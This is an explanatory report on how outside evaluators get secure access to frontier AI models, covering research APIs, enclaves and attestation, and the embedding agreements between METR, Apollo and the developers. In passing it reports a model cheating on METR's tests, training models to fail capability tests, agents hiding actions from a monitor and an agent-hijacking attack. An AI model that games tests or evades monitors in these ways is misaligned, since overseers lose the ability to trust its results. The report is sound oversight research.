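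Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access limited which projects they took on. Eight complained that APIs gave too little information about the models behind them. One published paper attributed a model's behaviour to a particular fine-tuning method, and its author later learned that the developer had not used that method. Researchers who tested capabilities had fewer complaints. They could do much of their work at the time by querying a model, preferably one they had fine-tuned, but they expected to need more access as models improved.

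Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a research API with five features beyond those of the commercial product:

- information about the model's size, training data and fine-tuning
- token scores and a choice of sampling methods
- old versions that stay available, so that others can repeat an experiment
- fine-tuning, with a clear account of how it works
- families of related models that differ in size or training

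The AL2 access level, from 2026, includes token scores, sampling methods and fine-tuning, so evaluators' basic needs seem to have changed little.

#### How the interface hides the weights

The developer can provide most of these features, including fine-tuning, while keeping the weights on its own servers. Interpretability work is harder to support this way, but Bucknall and Trager point out that an evaluator can learn from internal values without seeing them. The server can train a linear probe on the activations and return only the probe's scores. It can also set part of the model to zero and report how the answers change, without revealing the original values.

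Shevlane suggests a more general arrangement, in which a researcher sends the developer an analysis program, and the developer runs it on the model and returns the results. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal that would let outsiders write and debug such a program on a mock-up of the system before running it remotely on the real one.

An interface can limit how much data leaves the server, and evaluators can work within that limit more easily if they run their analysis there. Suppose the limit is 1 gigabyte a day. Stealing 671 gigabytes of weights, the size of the DeepSeek models described earlier, would take almost two years, even if every byte that left were part of the weights. The same limit would hamper an honest evaluator who wanted to take activations away. If a model has 60 layers and stores 7,000 two-byte values per token at each layer, a text of 10,000 tokens produces 8.4 gigabytes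 of activations, more than a week's allowance. An evaluator who runs the analysis on the server may need to take away only a few kilobytes of results.

This slows research, because an evaluator who spots something odd cannot look more closely at the data without writing another program and perhaps waiting for the developer to approve it. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees also doubted that an interface could hide enough, since interpretability work would reveal the number and size of a model's components. Knowing a model's size alone could encourage competitors to build one as large. Bucknall and Trager therefore propose tiers, with the most sensitive access reserved for researchers who have earned more trust. They acknowledge that somebody then has to decide fairly who belongs in each tier.

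Shevlane accepts that structured access concentrates power in the developer's hands, but argues that open release lets everyone use a model without giving them a say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. The first argument helps little when the developer's own claim is in dispute, because evaluators have to trust that the developer's server is running the right model and returning unaltered results. Secure enclaves may partly solve this problem. An independent host, which both papers suggest in some form, would reduce the conflict of interest but would need either a copy of the weights or control over part of the developer's servers.

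### Controls on people and accounts

An interface does not stop an intruder from using an evaluator's account, or an authorised evaluator from breaking the rules. Developers use other controls to address these risks, and each restricts the evaluator somewhat or slows their work.

#### On-site work

A developer can require evaluators to use machines in its offices, where files can leave only after a check. This reduces the risk of theft and accidental exposure, because sensitive material never reaches the evaluators' own computers. It can also benefit the evaluators, since a developer may show them internal reports that it would not send out.

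In return, evaluators have to bring their software and test questions onto the developer's network, which gives them much less privacy than CAISI had when it tested DeepSeek's models on its own servers. Setting up unfamiliar machines can also take a large part of a one-week test, and a small organisation cannot keep staff at several companies at once.

#### Expiring credentials

A login that expires on a set date directly addresses access persistence, which Hurel and colleagues rate as high for write access, connected tools and computing infrastructure. They also recommend hardware security keys, to guard against compromised credentials, and permission to reach only the systems the evaluation needs. The unauthorised use of Mythos shows why such limits matter, since a contractor's access to one part of a company's systems helped outsiders reach a restricted model.

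Once access ends, the evaluator can't rerun a test if the developer disputes a finding or a reader notices an anomaly. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping the tested checkpoint and agreeing in advance to reopen access for a dispute. Narrow permissions also hinder an evaluator who is trying to break a claim, because they may rule out the approach that the developer failed to consider.

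#### Logging

Developers can record evaluators' sessions and look for signs of distillation or a stolen account. But legitimate testing can look like distillation, because estimating how often a rare output appears can require collecting thousands of answers. Telling the developer about the planned tests beforehand reduces false alarms but reveals what the evaluator intends to measure.

Logs are also useful only if people search all of them. Anthropic first used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts for tests that had reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated first pass that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incident as severe.

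#### Vetting and contracts

Hurel and colleagues recommend screening an evaluator's staff and assessing its security before granting access. This makes compromised credentials and careless handling less likely, but it takes time and favours large organisations that already have security teams. Vetting alone is not enough, since LLaMA's weights leaked even though Meta had approved the researchers who received them.

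Contracts can cover risks that technical controls cannot, including what evaluators remember after their accounts close. The paper's suggested terms include confidentiality, destruction of data after the test, prompt notice of any breach, and a requirement to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. A contract cannot prevent a leak, but it gives evaluators a reason to be careful and lets the developer act afterwards.

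Some of these terms can also damage the evaluation itself. Hurel and colleagues propose a strict ban on recording data in a way that would allow distillation. If a contract defines this too broadly, the evaluator may be unable to keep transcripts, which were the only direct evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in METR's tests. Requiring the evaluator to delete all data at the end causes the same problem. It would be safer for the developer or an independent body to store the transcripts securely and give the evaluator a right to consult them if anyone challenges the result.

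The right controls depend on the type of access. Expiring logins and session logs address most of the risks in the matrix when an evaluator does a two-week rerun through queries. Requiring on-site work in that case would slow the evaluator for little extra security. An evaluator who fine-tunes a helpful-only model creates a more dangerous copy, so it is reasonable for the developer to insist on keeping the work on its own servers and deleting the copy at the end.

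## Running tests inside secure hardware

When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, the evaluator has to send the test questions there. Structured access therefore protects the weights but exposes the test questions to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that most proposals for outside access protect only the developer, and that evaluators need secrecy too.

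### Two sets of secrets

Bucknall and colleagues write the problem in set notation. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and *R*ₘ the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. *P*ₑ and *R*ₑ are the evaluator's equivalents. A mutual privacy problem exists when both sets of secrets overlap with the other side's needs:

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

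Developers want to hide a model's weights, architecture, training methods and the details of its safeguards, while evaluators want to hide their questions and scoring rules. Developers have no direct need to read the questions, but they may monitor queries to check that evaluators stay within agreed limits, and those queries contain the questions.

Evaluators keep tests secret mainly because a developer can train a model on any test it has seen, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Leaked questions raise scores on ordinary benchmarks, but they could raise or lower the score on a dangerous capability evaluation, because a developer claiming that its model cannot do something dangerous benefits from a low score and could train the model to fail.

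Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing its model and still controls the system during the tests.

Some developers offer not to store customers' queries, but evaluators cannot check that they keep this promise. The creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

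Secrecy can also make a test worse. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but think evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access and more information. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and vouch for the result, if both sides trusted it and the developer accepted some loss of control. Secure hardware is meant to replace that intermediary with a computer that neither side can look into.

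### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's data in memory and decrypts them only to compute with them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that this protects the data even if the operating system is compromised.

The owner of a rented computer could look at a customer's data. An enclave guards against this by creating a new encryption key each time it starts and destroying the key when it stops. The owner could also run a different program and send back false results, which remote attestation guards against. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

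As the enclave starts, it computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each layer of software before running it. In a common scheme, each new fingerprint also covers the previous one:

*m*ₖ = H(*m*ₖ₋₁ ‖ layer *k*)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Changing a single character in any layer changes the final value, which the chip signs.

To interpret this value, the evaluator needs to know which software produces it. Ideally, the software is public, and anyone who builds it from the source code gets the same file and the same hash. The evaluator includes a random number in the request so that nobody can replay an old answer, then compares the signed hash with the expected one. The signed report also contains a key that the enclave has just created, which ties the evaluator's encrypted connection to that enclave. A company attestation offers no such checks, so outsiders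 have to take the developer's word.

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) points out that an enclave does not hide its initial code, because the processor has to start from it unencrypted. The parties can begin with public software and send in their secret material afterwards.

### An evaluation from start to finish

Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, describe a procedure that uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined.

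1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hash and checks it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock model or mock test with invented contents, which the other can use while writing its code.
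4. Each side uploads its real code and its secret model or questions through an encrypted connection.
5. Each side reviews the code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have agreed.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

The review is difficult when the code is secret. A developer's code for running the model can reveal the architecture, and an evaluator's scoring code can reveal its method. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code, while the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list can consist of basic operations from a public machine learning library, none of which can send data out. The evaluator then knows that the developer's hidden code cannot copy the questions out of the enclave, even without knowing exactly what that code calculates.

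### What the signed result covers

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that the enclave publish a signed record of each test in a log that anyone can consult. The record ties together four items:

(H(model), H(test code), H(test questions), score)

Anyone can then confirm that this model got this score on this test, and neither side can later attach the score to a different model.

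A valid signature does not show that the test was good or that the model was well elicited. An enclave that runs a model with a poor scaffold and a small token budget will produce an authentic low score. In the notation of the first section, the record proves that *s*(*e*) was measured correctly for one set-up *e*, but it does not show how close that score is to *C*, the best score within the attacker's reach. A "cannot" claim therefore still needs the same evidence about elicitation.

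The hash also does not show that customers use the same weights. Schnabl and colleagues propose to show this by running the product in an enclave too. Before answering a customer, this enclave would check that the model's hash matches the audit record, and the customer would receive signed evidence with the answer. The developer would have to run its whole service this way. Even then, the match would not cover classifiers, system prompts or rerouting to other models unless the record included them.

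The UK government is still looking for practical ways to do this. Its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, asks for mechanisms to verify that a system is running exactly the approved weights.

Compression weakens the link further. Some enclaves have too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues let the developer compress it inside an enclave, which certifies that the small version came from the large one. They treat an audit of the small version as a valid approximation of an audit of the full model. But in their prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once, so compression may not explain the whole gap. A gap of that size could put the compressed model below a danger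 threshold that the full version would cross.

### The pilots so far

In 2024, OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic ran the first pilot, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's questions. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

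AISI's researchers could see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could see the evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not achieve its main goal of having two organisations trust an enclave with genuinely secret assets.

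Schnabl and colleagues ran three public benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a compressed Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, using an enclave on ordinary processors (CPUs) rented from Amazon. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU without an enclave. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but in its detailed results that ratio is for a CPU without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the cost of running on CPUs.

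Speed was a bigger problem. The model ran at 1.84 tokens per second in the enclave, compared with 202 on the GPU. At those rates, the 10 million tokens that McFadyen and colleagues allowed for each attempt would take about 63 days in the enclave and 14 hours on the GPU.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outsiders had tested a secret Google model with secret questions. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had ever processed, from MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks. AVERI's staff then decrypted and graded the model's answers. After AVERI's test, the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts.

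The technical report gives no scores. The pilot's prompts asked for harmful content on subjects from chemical weapons and cyberattacks to self-harm, so they tested what the model would say, not whether it could carry out a difficult and dangerous task.

The pilot also protected AVERI's prompts less completely than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. Google judged that rewriting its software to use only open-source components would take too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, a limit it knew about and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer do not collude against them. Here the cloud provider, Google, was also the developer AVERI was hiding its prompts from. The pilot still gave AVERI more protection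 than an ordinary API, through which Google would have received the prompts as plain text.

| Pilot | Model | Hardware | Cost of using the enclave | Secret assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | NVIDIA H100 GPU | Not measured | None; both were public stand-ins |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | Amazon CPUs | About 2.2 times the same work on a plain CPU | None; public model and benchmarks |
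| Pour Demain with Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs | 6.7% in ordinary use, 33% with tools for reading activations | Public model |
| Google, AVERI and Singapore, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | One NVIDIA H100 GPU | Not measured; the report cites NVIDIA's figure of under 5% | Weights and prompts |

### The distance to the largest models

Google's pilot used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, it could hold at most 80 billion parameters, while Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond a trillion. A trillion parameters would fill 13 such GPUs, not counting working memory. Servers usually have eight, so the protected area would have to span multiple machines linked by encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues name this as their next milestone.

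The test of GLM-5.1 came much closer to that size. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran the model in an enclave and used an AISI tool to read its activations. Both authors work at Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used.

According to the post, the encryption slows traffic between the CPU and the GPU but barely affects the GPU's own calculations. Normally the CPU can start a whole sequence of operations with one instruction, but the tool for reading activations requires it to issue them one at a time, which creates far more traffic to encrypt. In the post's detailed timings, the tool and the enclave together made the work almost five times slower, and most of the slowdown came from how the tool runs the model. The authors think a better design could remove some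 of it.

Other measurements suggest that ordinary use of an enclave adds little overhead. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found an overhead of a few per cent for running models on NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, if the operator configures the system correctly. *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that its security software added a single-digit percentage overhead when serving an 8-billion-parameter model, not counting the overhead of the protected hardware itself. Tinfoil (2026) notes that public measurements on the previous generation of hardware had mostly covered only a single GPU.

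No published pilot appears to have tested a very large model while keeping both sides' information secret. Doing so raises problems that neither test faced, such as hiding the architecture of a model spread over many machines. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on testing models when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential.

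### Side channels and trust in the manufacturer

A computation can leak information through side channels, such as its timing or memory use, even if nobody can read the data directly. Schnabl and colleagues cite three published attacks on enclave technology, from 2021, 2024 and 2025, one of which used a side channel. The signed report identifies the software and firmware versions, so users can reject versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect them against flaws that nobody has reported yet. The 2024 pilot's organisers warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal proprietary details of the model.

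Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which controls the certificates and some firmware that outsiders cannot inspect. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware. If each of *k* systems has an independent chance *q* of being broken, an attacker could forge every result with probability *q*ᵏ, and at least one system would leak the secrets with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For example, if *q* were 5%, adding a second system would cut the risk of a forged result from 5% to 0.25% but raise the risk of a leak from 5% to almost 10%. A second system therefore makes most sense when a false result would do more damage than a leak.

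### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust the hardware manufacturer. They let one party prove a statement to another without revealing the secret information behind it. A developer could publish a hash of its weights, run the model, and produce a proof that a model with that hash gave the answers. The evaluator would check the proof without seeing the weights.

The proof takes a lot of computation to produce because it has to account for the model's entire calculation. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such method for language models and other networks as "orders of magnitude slower". If it were 1,000 times slower, to use an illustrative figure, the attempt that took 14 hours on a GPU would take about 19 months. An enclave with 5% overhead would add about 42 minutes.

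Existing designs for zero-knowledge audits also don't hide the evaluator's tests from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two proposals assume the developer can see the whole audit. In 2025 they knew of no work that would let an API's operator prove it was not recording an evaluator's queries. For the large language models that developers make dangerous capability claims about, enclaves are currently the more practical option.

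### Tests that don't fit a fixed program

Enclaves work best for rerunning a known test, because both sides can agree on the code in advance and the result is a score. An evaluator who is trying to disprove a claim changes the prompts, tools and scaffold after each failure. In the 2024 pilot, steps other than moving files and computing took almost 27 of the 28 minutes. At that rate, fifty revisions would take about 22 hours of both sides' time. Small changes might need less review than a new program, but code that accesses real secrets would need more. Trask and colleagues wrote in 2026 that legal agreements and code review had become the main bottleneck.

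The two sides could instead approve a general program once that lets the evaluator send any prompt and read any answer. The developer could not then see whether the evaluator was misusing the model. That might be acceptable for a released model with its safeguards on, but would be a serious concern for a helpful-only variant.

Schnabl and colleagues propose letting only a score leave the enclave. This protects the developer better, but it can hide problems with the test, such as the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs.

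Tests of AI agents also need tools, and practice systems for the agents to attack. The parties have to run these inside the enclave or open an approved channel to them, and each addition gives both sides more software to check. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make hacking tests safer, because a model that altered its scaffold or weights would change the hash and stop the test. But the enclaves they describe measure software when it loads, so catching such a change would require further measurements during the run.

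The developer and the evaluator may also have to be available at the same time. The Amazon enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used lose all their data when they restart, so after a crash the developer must resend the weights and the evaluator must resend the questions.

Fine-tuning inside an enclave looks technically possible. Khan and colleagues measured training as well as ordinary use, and Tinfoil reports working with a partner on further training of Kimi K2-Thinking, a large open-weight model, under the same kind of protection. The method that Schnabl and colleagues use to certify a compressed model could also certify that a fine-tuned model came from a particular original. But evaluators usually fine-tune by trial and error, adjusting the examples or settings as training goes, and this is slow when both sides must fix the program in advance. None of the four pilots tried fine-tuning,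 so nobody has yet shown that an evaluator can train a secret model on secret examples and get results as good as with direct access.

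## Who grants access: agreements, standards and law

A secure enclave can hide each side's secrets from the other, but the developer still has to agree to the test. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, and customers can test a public product within its terms of service. For almost everything else, the developer decides who gets access, what they may examine and how much they may publish.

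### How voluntary access grew

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. The group that later became METR tested GPT-4 but did not receive the final version or permission to fine-tune the model. Google DeepMind shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra with outside groups with its safety training and filters on, and did not allow fine-tuning. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for legal protection for independent testing and a direct channel for reporting flaws, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

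Governments were next to get access. In 2024 OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company benefited from such agreements. CAISI, the US institute's successor, used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product. It found two previously unknown security flaws, which it at first thought nobody could exploit. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

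OpenAI could repair those flaws, so the test helped the company. A company has less to gain from inviting outsiders to show that its model has crossed a capability threshold, because that finding may delay a release or require expensive protections.

Voluntary access has also been uneven. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the organisation's assessments of new models for deception and related behaviour between August 2024 and July 2026. Of the 16 entries, 12 are for OpenAI models, three for Anthropic models, one for a Meta model and none for a Google model. The Anthropic entries include the evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo abandoned. Apollo's own choices may explain part of this pattern, but an evaluator cannot assess an unreleased model unless its developer cooperates.

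In 2026 evaluators began to examine whole companies as well as single models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the raw chains of thought and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its public report.

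Later that year METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August and look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, of which the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

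### The argument over publication

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to follow and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

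In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One existing contract that Reuters saw could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

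Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

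A right to redact can still have much the same effect as a veto. Information that a company regards as intellectual property, such as how it trained a model for a particular task, may be what a reader needs to judge the risk. The effect of redaction depends largely on how narrowly the agreement defines what the company may remove, and on whether the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing.

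### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic answered both questions for one evaluator on 15 October, when it announced three tiers of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
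| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator that Anthropic has placed in the third tier. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists these three areas as the main grounds for redaction.

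Anthropic cannot block METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. If Anthropic removes something, METR can describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the material. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI, where readers could not have learned from the evaluators that anything was missing.

An evaluator can rerun a capability test or improve a scaffold without knowing how the model is built. But a strict reading of the ban on architecture could rule out work on activations, because that work tends to reveal the number and size of a model's layers.

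The scheme gives less access to the people who check claims about weapons. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It agreed to review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. Anthropic was also working on an agreement with Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, that would cover model evaluations and adversarial testing.

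Until those terms change, Anthropic could lawfully stop SecureBio from publishing a conclusion that contradicts the company's "cannot" claim about biological weapons. Anthropic might never do so, but readers have less reason to trust a published endorsement when the company could have suppressed a criticism.

### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again. ITPro reports that Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will do the model-internals work described earlier.

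Apollo's agreement is the most fully described. Its team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The claim about strong tests resembles a "cannot" claim, so it too depends on how hard the evaluators search. Apollo is better placed to search hard than an ordinary customer because OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, promises it unreleased models, training checkpoints and computing resources for independent tests.

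UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that Apollo may examine only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would endanger security or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders who never see the withheld material will find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld it.

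The two best-documented arrangements compare as follows. The details of METR's dealings with staff come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Anthropic's models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about models subverting control |
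| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records relevant to the four claims |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property |
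| Publication | No approval needed; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo's own conclusions; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |

Apollo needs attestation or independent proof before it can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it. METR's announced terms at Anthropic include no equivalent requirement.

### The dispute over Altman's pledge

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the program's assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that interviews matter because staff point out what evaluators have overlooked.

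OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and can ask for official statements about things they have heard informally. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets those commitments. He welcomes it, since nobody forced OpenAI to act, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman pledged.

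The dispute follows OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers attribute their dismissal to their outspokenness or their work with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says they broke its rules for sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He now says Altman's pledge was an overpromise that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. OpenAI responded that it remains committed to third-party evaluators and agrees with the researchers' recommendations about them, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

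The critics have the better case on the wording of the pledge. Few employees have to consult the company before a serious conversation with a colleague, and METR's terms at Anthropic show that a developer can treat outside evaluators more like staff. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, and later agreements could still meet the pledge.

### The case for working inside

Apollo's other argument for embedded evaluators, besides timing, is that a developer that chooses which records to share can leave out unfavourable ones. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo therefore wants the same access as an employee, including to data, logs and documents that a developer might prefer to hide.

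The article gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. If a model passes a test of whether it resists being shut down, only someone who can read the training records can establish whether the developer trained it to do well on that test.

The same reasoning applies when a developer reports that its model scored below a dangerous capability threshold. An ordinary evaluator can rerun the test and try other set-ups, but an embedded evaluator could also ask the staff who built the scaffold whether they considered it finished, and search the company's records for an unreported run that scored above the threshold. Such a run would refute the claim without any new testing. If the search covered all the relevant records and found none, that would support the claim more strongly than a company attestation does.

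Apollo Research also proposes that outside organisations build up skill in detecting deceptive models and apply it at several developers. Developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders can, but this specialised skill does little to improve their products. Apollo accepts that the plan works only if outside assessment becomes the norm across the industry.

That plan conflicts with a security measure that Reuters reported from the October talks. To prevent leaks, developers and evaluators discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluator with few qualified staff would then have to choose between companies, and comparing them would take longer.

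The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, holds that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it. It considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is approaching a capability threshold, or when a test needs specialised or classified knowledge that the developer lacks. This supports outside testing for biological and cyber threats in particular, which the first embedded agreements mostly do not cover.

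### What embedding does not solve

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that full access gives such a team more documents than it can read while also designing its own tests. A rough calculation supports him. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need about 3,200 working days to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's automated search flagged in the summer. An embedded team therefore has to read a sample or rely on AI tools that it must also check.

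Anthropic likened METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and procedures refined over decades. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. Evaluators who know that a harsh report could end their access may feel pressure to write a favourable one, even if the company never asks for it. More money would not remove this pressure. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but donors cannot give it access to unreleased models.

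The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how this dependence can affect the work. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. They also acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

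This candour helps readers judge the report. It also shows that a developer can influence an evaluator even without a right of veto. Competition among evaluators could worsen this problem if companies favour those that are easiest to work with.

Developers can reasonably cite security as a reason to limit access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reuters reports that the companies also considered having their own employees observe embedded teams at work. This would make leaks less likely, but staff may hesitate to criticise their employer in front of a colleague. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

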